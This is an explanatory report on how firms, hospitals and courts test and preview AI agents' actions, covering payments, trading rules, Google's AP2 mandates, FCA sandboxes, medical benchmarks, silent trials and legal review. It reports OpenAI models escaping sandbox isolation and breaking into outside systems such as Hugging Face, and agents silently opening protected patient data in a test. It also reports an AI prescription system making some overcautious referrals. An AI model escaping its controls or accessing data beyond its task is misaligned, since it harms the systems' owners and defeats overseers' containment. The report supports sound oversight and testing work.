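The release is the commit step, the last point at which the preview can stop the payment. How long the firm then has to withdraw it depends on the payment network. Britain's Bacs system, which many firms use for wages and batches of supplier payments, takes three working days, so a firm that spots a mistake the same afternoon may be able to withdraw the batch. A Faster Payments transfer usually arrives within seconds. The banks settle with each other later, but that delay doesn't help the payer because the recipient already has the money.

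Many firms don't let the person who prepared a payment release it. This two-person rule makes fraud harder, since a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives a second person a chance to notice an honest mistake. An agent can easily take the first role, preparing the payment for a human to release. The process still formally involves two parties, but only one is a person. The employee who used to type in the account number might have remembered that the supplier had banked elsewhere for ten years. If nobody else takes over that check, the person releasing the payment is the only human who sees it, and she sees a preview rather than the invoice.

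A firm could keep two humans in the process and have the agent only enter the payment details, which gives up some of the savings. Or it could have a second agent release the payment, but this is a weaker safeguard if both agents run on the same model, because a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other. Human approval can also fail. In 2020, three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

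The rule also fails if the agent can log in as the person who releases payments. Banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based mainly on anonymous banking and industry sources. Keeping those credentials out of the agent's reach would be safer. For example, releasing a payment could require a physical security key, so that the agent can't do it with a password it found in an email.

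### Trading rules: tests before launch, limits afterwards

Paper trading is the traders' version of shadow mode. The system receives live market prices and decides what to buy and sell, but software records the orders instead of placing them and estimates what they would have earned. Paper trading is cheap and shows how a system responds to current news. The estimates can be unreliable, partly because simulated orders don't move prices as real ones can.

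Trading is also the part of finance with the most detailed testing rules. In the EU, they come from MiFID II, the main law on investment markets, and from RTS 6, a set of technical standards the Commission adopted in 2016. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), sets out how national regulators should supervise compliance with these rules. Firms must run stress tests, scenario analysis and conformance tests, which check that a system works properly with the exchange's systems. RTS 6 also requires a test environment separate from the live one. Before launch, the firm must set limits on such things as the number of instruments the algorithm trades and the size of its orders, so a new algorithm has to start with something like a limited live pilot.

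To pass the stress test, a firm must show with reasonable assurance that its systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. If its busiest day had 40,000 trades, the systems should handle 80,000. The test measures only capacity, so an agent that places bad orders could still pass.

A human approval step does not exempt a firm from these rules. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with limited or no human intervention. According to ESMA, this includes cases where a trader authorises each order, because the computer has still determined the parameters. A tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic. So a firm appears to need the full set of tests if its agent writes "buy 2,000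 shares at up to 14 pounds" and waits for a click, but not if the agent writes "this company looks cheap" and leaves the trader to set and place the order.

That is an inference from a definition that covers any computer algorithm, not a ruling on agents built from language models. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, also describes ESMA's reading of the term as broad. The briefing includes considerations on AI, according to ESMA's announcement (2026), but it is non-binding.

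Retesting may be the hardest requirement to meet with an agent. Firms must test again after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm that rents its agent's model from an AI company may not know when the model changes. Respondents to the FCA's consultation complained that suppliers continuously update large models in ways users cannot see. The firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys, so it would be wise to insist on a fixed model version, or at least to rerun a standard set of tests every week.

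After launch, hard limits apply to each order. RTS 6 requires firms to have automatic controls that block or cancel orders outside a set price range or above a maximum value or volume, and to limit the number of messages they send to the exchange. Firms also need a kill function that cancels all unexecuted orders at once. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, places similar duties on brokers. They must have controls to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule covers a broker's access to the market regardless of what kind of program wrote the order, so it should apply to an agent's orders too.

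These limits work faster than any human approver could, but they check only what someone has expressed as a number. Suppose a client wants to sell 2,000 shares at 14 pounds each and the agent tries to sell 20,000. The order is worth 280,000 pounds, so a cap of 250,000 stops it. If the agent instead sells 2,000 shares in the wrong company at a similar price, the order is worth about 28,000 pounds and goes through, though a trader looking at a preview might catch the mistake. The limits' effectiveness also depends on how carefully each firm sets them. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but practices often differed and were not always robust.

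Financial supervisors are still working out what to require of AI agents. Ofonagoro's *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026) reports that US and European banking regulators are scrutinising them. Britain's FCA plans a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also considers that agents need continuous assurance, beyond a test before launch.

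### Signing a basket or signing a limit

Consumers who let an agent shop for them face the same choice between approving each action and setting limits. Today's payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the home page of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). When an agent makes the purchase, the shop can't tell whether the customer authorised it. AP2 is an open set of technical rules intended to fix this. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a guide by the vendor Eco, but the number of partners doesn't show how many people use it.

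The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, describes two ways to create them.

In the first, the customer is present. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs the resulting checkout, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model. The customer sees the exact basket and signs two mandates, one for the shop and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a digest of the checkout, so the purchase should fail if the agent later changes an item or a price.

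This is a full preview, because the customer sees the action before it takes effect and the mandates tie the commit to what she saw. It also avoids one weakness of an agent's own plan, since the customer isn't relying on the agent's summary of the purchase. According to the specification, though, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job.

In the second way, the customer is absent when the purchase is made. She signs an "open" mandate beforehand, with limits such as "one pair of running shoes, size 42, no more than 100 pounds". When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs the exact checkout with its own digital key. The shop and the payment companies receive both documents and use ordinary code to check that the purchase fits the customer's limits. Older pages call the open mandate an intent mandate and the signed checkout a cart mandate. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, which documents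 software that uses the older names, describes a setting that lets the agent buy without further approval once the conditions are met.

An open mandate is more like a trading limit than a preview, because the customer signs it before there is a specific purchase to review. It caps her losses and needs no human attention at the time of purchase, but it also approves every purchase that fits her limits, including some she would have refused. The checks would stop a pair of shoes costing 130 pounds, but not a 95-pound pair in a colour she hates from a shop that takes no returns, unless she had thought to exclude it. She would first see those shoes when the parcel arrived.

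The specification includes some sensible protections for open mandates. Each mandate names the agent's key, so another agent that steals the mandate can't use it, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry time that allows the agent to finish the task. The agent must not present the same mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. This rule is less convincing because it relies on the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker, so a careful payment company would keep its own list of used mandates.

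Both kinds of mandate leave evidence for a dispute. A signed basket can prove that the customer approved these shoes at this price, while an open mandate can prove only that she allowed a purchase like this one. The specification is a design document and has no data on how often either method allows a wrong purchase.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's two programmes

The FCA, a financial regulator, helps firms with both early experiments and live use. For early experiments, it runs a technical sandbox, described on its *Supercharged Sandbox* page. Firms get a secure cloud environment, powerful computing and synthetic datasets, which are artificial records that imitate real financial data. The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first round, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and 21 of 199 for the second, which runs from July to December 2026. The second group is exploring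 several uses, including safer payments by agents.

The FCA launched AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Participants work with the regulator and Advai, an AI testing company, on questions such as risk management and monitoring. In April 2026, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. The uses being tested again include payments by agents. Testing should finish by the end of the year.

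Unlike the Supercharged Sandbox, live testing can show how an agent performs with real customers and a bank's ageing computer systems. Respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted live testing because regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills often kept their AI projects from reaching customers, even when the technology worked. They also observed that a model can behave very differently in real use from how it behaved in earlier tests. Of the 67 respondents, 52 were not regulated firms, and these included consultancies and AI companies that stood to gain from a live testing service.

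Few results have been published. The FCA's pages on the two programmes give the number of applicants and participants but not the number of errors. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026) contains praise from delegates but no measurements. An evaluation of AI Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027.

In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice that draws partly on the two programmes. It includes 20 short case studies, which the FCA describes as illustrative, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, and that some deployed tools before deciding who was responsible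 for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them. In a better example, a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. These cases show that testing varies a lot between firms, but not how common each practice is.

Companies involved in the sandbox make stronger claims. *Accelerating Responsible AI Innovation in Financial Services*, by NayaOne, which helps to run the sandbox, states that participating teams reported validating vendors' products faster. Aveni, which sells software for checking agents, took part in the first round. FF News' *Aveni Proves Real-time Agent Assurance in FCA's Inaugural Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) presents Aveni's pilot as a demonstration that testing before launch and monitoring afterwards can "unlock safe deployment" of agents. Both companies profit if readers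 believe these claims. Faster validation isn't necessarily accurate, and a pilot in a sandbox can't establish that deployment is safe. The FCA states that taking part doesn't mean it approves of a product.

### How US banks tightened their controls

*Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that major American banks were limiting access by outside agents, such as a shopping assistant that logs in to a customer's account. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, told investors that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank. AP2 partly addresses this worry by giving the agent a payment credential with a limited scope, so it doesn't need the customer's password, but a bank would still have to decide which agents to trust.

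The other restrictions concern the banks' own agents and resulted from a sandbox failure. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Several large and mid-sized US banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, Business Standard reported on 23 November, although no bank had suffered such an incident.

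Two of the report's sources said that banks were keeping test environments isolated from their live systems. RTS 6 has required this of trading firms for years, but the July incident showed that an agent may look for a way across the boundary, which older trading software would not do. An agent in a bank's test environment might find a forgotten connection to the live payment system, or a real password in a copied database. Artificial records reduce the second risk because they needn't contain real passwords.

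Banks are also limiting the damage an agent could do if it escaped its controls. Four sources described separating agents from critical systems and reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent and identify any processes it has started. One said banks were restricting how long agents can keep working. Shutting down an agent can also cause problems, so banks are testing backup procedures for work such as loan processing and fraud detection.

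According to one source, banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks are also keeping these records where the agent can't alter them. Both changes would make previews easier to check later. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for the US banking regulator, told Reuters that banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not identify.

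One anonymous source said that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. If so, a testing failure in another industry made banks more reluctant to use the technology, even though none of them had been harmed. This fits the idea that confidence in testing affects how much firms use agents. But it is a single remark about new models rather than agents specifically, and the report gives no adoption figures from before or after July. All the major US banks still deploy agents, including in payments.

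## How do hospitals and clinics test and preview agent actions?

A hospital can test an agent in much the same order as an accounts department does, first on a test copy of the record system, then on real patients in shadow mode, and then by having it draft orders that wait for a clinician's signature. An order for potassium is a good example to follow through these stages. The dose is easy to calculate, but mistakes are dangerous because too little or too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat.

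*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which an agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and order replacement potassium if it is low. The dosing rule is 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 below a level of 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get 30 milliequivalents. An agent might use last week's result, pick the wrong patient or miscalculate the dose. It might also calculate the dose correctly for someone with failing kidneys, for whom extra potassium could be lethal.

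### A test copy of the record system

MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's electronic record system. It holds about 785,000 records on 100 patients, including lab results, diagnoses and past orders. Jiang and colleagues took real patients' records from a Stanford research database without names, then shifted the dates and added invented names and addresses. Agents read and write records through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data that most commercial record systems support, so they send the same kinds of request as they would in a working hospital. Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which range from finding a lab result to ordering a referral.

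The agents' orders never reach this record system, though, because restarting it takes about 90 seconds and Jiang and colleagues didn't want to reset it after every task. Their software checks only the format of an order, tells the agent that the order succeeded, and saves it for grading against hand-written rules. This grading can catch an order for 40 units where 30 was correct, but the agent never has to deal with a rejected order or a warning about the patient's kidneys.

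In January 2025, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. That score is now dated, but the breakdown by task type is still useful. Claude completed 85% of the tasks that only required looking something up and 54% of those that required an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed fewer tasks overall (62%) but 71% of those that required an action. A hospital that wanted an agent to place orders could have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the overall ranking.

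A second version of MedAgentBench added 300 multi-step tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians about patient records, but agents only answer them and place no orders.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the problem of orders that don't change the record. It runs each task on its own isolated record server, where the agent's orders take effect, and a program inspects the record afterwards. The 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. They average 27 tool calls, which makes them much longer than MedAgentBench's. They are split into 670 checkpoints, which test whether the agent found the right data, reasoned correctly, placed the right orders and wrote a sound note. Code can check the orders reliably, but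 another language model grades much of the reasoning and the notes, so those marks are less reliable.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open-source model 19%. A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, since an agent can fail by leaving something out of a note. Stronger models have come out since these results appeared in May 2026, so the best score is probably higher now.

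Consistency may matter more to a hospital than the headline score. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three of its runs on only 28% of tasks. If it had a 46% chance on every task, that figure would be about 10% (0.46^3), so it must handle some tasks quite dependably and fail others nearly every time. It completes the rest only some of the time, and a single test of those tasks can mislead, because an agent that orders the right dose in the test may order the wrong one on the ward.

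A test copy can also reveal behaviour that no clinician would notice. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) describes a test with 100 synthetic patients whose identifying details were replaced with unique markers. When an agent opened protected information, the researchers counted a leak if a marker appeared in its answer and "silent access" if none did. They combined nine clinical tasks with seven ways of framing an attack and four levels of access policy, for 25,200 combinations across the 100 patients. The policies reduced unnecessary access but didn't eliminate it. A doctor who saw only the finished potassium order wouldn't know if the agent had also opened the patient's home address.

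### Silent trials

In medicine, shadow mode is also called a "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). To test the potassium agent this way, researchers would hide its draft orders from ward staff and later compare them with what the doctors ordered.

Running such a trial takes a fair amount of supporting software. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) built a reusable version and installed it at three institutions to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from images of tissue. The software searches for new cases on a schedule, sends each image to the model, which stays unchanged throughout the trial, and logs the result or the failure. Because the searches overlap, it uses idempotency keys, like those that prevent duplicate bank payments, to avoid processing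 an image twice. The log shows how many eligible cases the system found, how often it failed and how long it took.

These operational measures are a major reason to run a silent trial. They show whether data arrive in time, while a replay of old records can hide delays. For example, last year's records all include the morning's lab result, but on the ward that result might arrive an hour after the doctor has to decide.

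Choosing what to compare the agent's orders with is harder. The doctor's order is the obvious choice, but the doctor may be wrong, and several doses may be acceptable. Independent experts can judge each draft, at some expense. Researchers can also use patient outcomes. For software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends comparing silent predictions with the drug's observed benefits and side effects, and counting how often a patient falls outside the group the model can handle. Outcomes are a weaker guide when the agent and the doctor disagree, because if the agent would have ordered 30 units and the doctor ordered 60, the next lab result shows only the effect of 60.

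### The kidney trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of such a trial. The model was an image classifier, not an agent. It predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team at a Toronto children's hospital recorded the model's predictions during clinic visits, while doctors treated patients as usual without seeing the predictions. The researchers later checked which patients had surgery.

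In earlier testing, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. In the silent trial, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't.

The team first suspected two causes: the new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Both differences were real, but giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84.

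By then the researchers had used the trial's data to repair the model, so the same data could no longer test it fairly. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.92, and the model caught 99% of the obstructed kidneys, though it also flagged nearly half of the others. They also found that a prediction took under a minute, and they asked families how they felt about AI in their care.

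Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, say that comparing the old and new populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. That seems fair, but the comparison would have helped only if the team had thought to include file formats. The same sort of fault could easily affect the potassium agent, for example if the live laboratory system reports a very low level as "<2.5" while the test copy always contained a plain number.

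There is no agreed standard for these trials. A review in *Nature Health* led by Lana Tikhomirov found that how researchers ran them and what they measured varied widely, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some researchers used measures with no clinical value, and others did not report how the model performed in a clinical setting. The review found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, Campanella and colleagues report. The CANAIRI project is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, co-wrote both the review and the Toronto study and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

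Ethical requirements also vary. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) places shadow mode second in its sequence of stages and pairs it with ethics review. The next example went ahead as a "service evaluation", which didn't need formal ethical approval.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that seven hospital trusts first ran in shadow mode. The software, again a classifier, looks for 124 kinds of abnormality and can move suspicious X-rays up the queue so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Each hospital must first decide which abnormalities count as suspicious, and the trusts used shadow mode to make that decision.

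In June and July 2024, the system analysed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and no clinician saw the results. Two months was too short to learn which of those patients had cancer. The team therefore also ran the system on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, and assumed that 1% of the 2024 group (138 patients) had a cancer visible on the X-ray. The team compared three settings.

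| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | New X-rays given priority | Estimated cancers left in the ordinary queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 1,490 | 13 |
| 32 (chosen) | 95.9% | 2,987 | 6 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 5,234 | 4 |

Prioritizing 41 abnormalities instead of 32 would have moved about two more cancers up the queue, but it would also have added 2,247 priority X-rays. More than a third of the X-rays would then have been urgent, making the prioritization much less useful. Shadow mode is well suited to this decision because it depends on how common each abnormality is among ordinary patients, which can't be learned from a collection of cancer cases.

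The older group included only X-rays on which a radiologist had reported an abnormality at the time, so the 95.9% doesn't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the assumed 1%, because nobody followed up the new patients. Some authors work for the companies that supply the software and the platform it runs on.

### Output that nobody sees

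*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) points out that silent trials, in which clinicians don't see the AI's output, can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but can't establish that AI reduces workload, changes decisions or improves patients' health. Showing those effects requires a study in which clinicians see the output, with a suitable comparison group.

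Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should treat AI output as an intervention, like a drug, and measure its effect on patient outcomes, because it helps patients only by changing what someone does. Even if the potassium agent's drafts were right 95% of the time, matching the doctors' own orders, patients could be worse off if doctors responded by no longer looking at kidney results. A less accurate agent could still help if its drafts reminded busy doctors about low results they would have overlooked, but a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the drafts, would favour the more accurate agent.

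*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* proposes three stages after the silent one for testing software that helps prescribe heart-rhythm drugs. The first is a small study with clinicians to look for automation bias and count how often they override the software. The second is a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and the third is monitoring in routine use.

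*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18, of which only some monitored a system in live use. There is even less evidence on agents. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered trials and found that hardly any tested semi-autonomous or generative systems on new patients.

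Shadow mode is also a poor test of tasks with several steps. The potassium agent, for example, may check the record several times a day. By its second check, the record contains the doctor's order, not the agent's, so researchers would learn little about how the agent follows up its own orders.

### Orders that wait for a signature

Once clinicians can see the drafts, the hospital has an approval gate. Jiang and colleagues imagine a pneumonia agent that calculates the patient's risk scores, checks allergies and drug interactions, and queues antibiotics for a physician to review and sign. The potassium agent would work the same way. Its preview should show the patient's name, the dose, the potassium level the dose is based on, the time of that blood test and the latest kidney results. Without the test results and their timing, the doctor can check the calculation but can't tell whether the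 order is a good idea.

The hospital can now easily record how many drafts doctors sign unchanged, how many they edit or delete, and how long they take. But if doctors sign 97% of drafts unchanged, the agent may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading. The hospital needs someone else to review a sample of the signed orders to find out which, and to estimate what share of errors the gate catches. Trials of order confirmation and studies of AI-drafted messages provide more direct evidence of how carefully clinicians check.

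Drafts can become outdated, as previewed payments can. The software should check the latest potassium level when the doctor signs, because a noon result of 3.6 would make an order based on the morning's 3.2 unnecessary.

Agents can also draft clinical notes for signature. A wrong note stays in the record, where the next doctor or agent may rely on it, even though it doesn't directly cause a patient to receive a drug, as a wrong order can. Omissions are hard to catch in a preview because a note that leaves out an allergy still looks normal.

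### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah officials have planned to remove the signature. A pilot launched in January 2026 lets the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. It fits the definition of a regulatory sandbox because real patients take part under conditions agreed with the state. The patient answers questions online, and the system either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, so its task is narrower than the potassium order.

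Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and then the AI handles renewals in that class on its own. As described, the threshold is a number of reviews, not a level of accuracy. A mistake that happens once in 500 renewals could easily not appear in the first 250.

Utah has released results from the first five months of its pilot, which TechTarget covers in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

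Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information before approving about 65 of them. Those 65 are the cases to watch if the state removes the review. Some of these renewals would probably be harmless, because a doctor may ask for a lab test that turns out to be normal, but the published percentages don't show how many. About 87 of the 1,000 requests would send a patient to a doctor unnecessarily. The state's AI office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

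The 91% doesn't measure accuracy, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and might not notice a question it had failed to ask. They also knew what it had recommended, which invites automation bias. A fairer test would have some doctors interview the patients themselves without seeing the AI's answer. Doctronic's own figure, a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans, is even less relevant because it comes from 500 urgent care cases that the company reviewed itself.

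Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with every recommendation going to a doctor. Michelle Mello of Stanford worries that once a state has accepted such a system, the vendor could change it substantially with less scrutiny than it got at the start. The 250 reviews would then apply to an earlier version of the product.

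Federal law on this is unsettled. In January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, declined to comment on the pilot and said it was outside the agency's purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said the agency might leave the matter to the states or eventually decide that the product needs authorisation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its requirements and the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. This gives Doctronic some reassurance but falls well short of approval, and a hospital elsewhere couldn't rely on it to let its potassium agent order without a signature.

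## How do law firms and courts check agent work before it takes effect?

A lawyer can preview an agent's work more easily than a clerk releasing a payment or a doctor signing an order, because most legal actions are documents. Software doesn't need to predict or simulate anything, since the lawyer can read the same draft the judge will read. The draft doesn't take effect until someone files it with the court, serves it on the other side (delivers it formally), signs it, or discloses it to an opponent.

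Even an accurate preview can leave out information the reviewer needs. For example, a brief may rely on a decision that a higher court has since overturned, and a reviewer can't tell that from the brief alone. The errors a reviewer can catch depend on the type of document and how the software presents it.

### Marked-up contracts

When an agent revises a contract, lawyers usually review the changes as a redline, a version in which the word processor marks every insertion and deletion. If the agent has changed the payment period in a supply contract from 30 days to 60, the lawyer sees "30" struck out and "60" beside it.

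But a redline marks only changes, so it can't show that a clause is missing from both versions. If neither version limits the manufacturer's liability, a lawyer who reads only the coloured text probably won't notice. A checklist of the clauses such a contract should contain would help. Redlines can also make a large change look small. For example, a new definition of "losses" takes up one marked line but alters every clause that uses the word.

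The method also depends on the software recording every change. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy, quotes a February 2026 court memorandum explaining that counsel filed a brief without noticing an AI tool's changes to it. Comparing the final file with the last version that a person approved should expose such changes. AI reviewers can miss changes too. When Vals AI tested legal agents for *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), it found that its language-model graders could not see inserted and deleted text without a software fix.

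### Drafts with linked sources

If the manufacturer's supplier sues, the agent might draft a motion asking the court to dismiss the claim. The motion will cite earlier court decisions, and a good preview links each citation to the decision.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool with such links to help court staff review default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a claim (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The tool's language model picks out passages from the case files, and ordinary code searches for each passage in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining passages. Readers can be fairly confident that the quoted words appear in the case files, but they still have to judge whether those words support the conclusion.

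A legal citation may name a case that doesn't exist, pair one case's name with another's reference number, give the wrong page number, misquote the case, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such errors, most of which the researchers had planted in excerpts from old appeal briefs. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5 and could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of them. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. False alarms were a bigger problem. Judging by the published scores, only about four in ten of its warnings were right, even though roughly a quarter of the citations contained an error.

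Checking every link still won't reveal what the agent left out. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that nothing in a draft indicates a missing authority, so a reviewer can find one only by redoing the research. Having to redo the research removes much of the reason for using an agent.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that missing content is a larger problem than bad citations. The benchmark has 413 questions about US law, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. On 29.5% of questions, agents missed at least one of the most important points. In another 4.3% of runs, they made every required point but cited a source that was invalid or was not the authority they claimed. A reviewer who clicked every link would catch the bad citations but could easily approve many of the answers with missing points.

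### Samples of sorted documents

Before a trial, each side usually has to give the other relevant documents, but it may hold back privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. An agent can sort 100,000 of the manufacturer's emails much faster than people can. Nobody will reread them all, so the firm checks a random sample.

If an agent marks 80,000 emails as irrelevant, and lawyers read 1,000 of them and find 10 that are relevant, the agent has probably missed about 800 in total. The firm can then decide whether that is tolerable. Williams notes that such estimates work because the set of documents is fixed and countable. They don't work for briefs, because finding that ten briefs are sound doesn't show that the next one is correct.

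Sampling is bad at finding rare, serious mistakes. If 10 privileged emails remain among the 20,000 that will go to the other side, a random sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none of them. Searching for the names of the client's lawyers would probably find more. Disclosure is also hard to undo, because even if a court orders the other side to return an email, anyone who has read it will still know what it said.

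Review can also come too late to prevent a leak. If the agent sends the emails to an outside AI service for sorting, it discloses them while still reading, before it has produced anything to review. Looking something up is usually harmless for a payment agent, but it can be the most damaging side effect at a law firm, so the firm has to control it through the agent's permissions.

### Test filings

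Some courts offer lawyers a training version of their electronic filing system, where a firm could let its agent practise. Test filings might show that the agent's file is too large or that it has chosen the wrong document type. But filing systems check a document's form, not its legal content, so a brief full of invented cases could pass.

The firm should also not give the agent its live court login. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The court recommended sanctions partly because he had abandoned duties he could not delegate. It would probably take the same view of a lawyer who let an agent file unreviewed papers.

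### When nobody checks the citations

Courts now regularly receive filings that cite invented cases. These are failures of review as well as of AI, because someone filed a draft that contained the error. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The list had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data. Williams puts the total above 2,293.

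People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill AI's count, entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The list can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

It probably also understates subtler errors. In an April 2026 ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a New York judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. He left out real cases that she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading".

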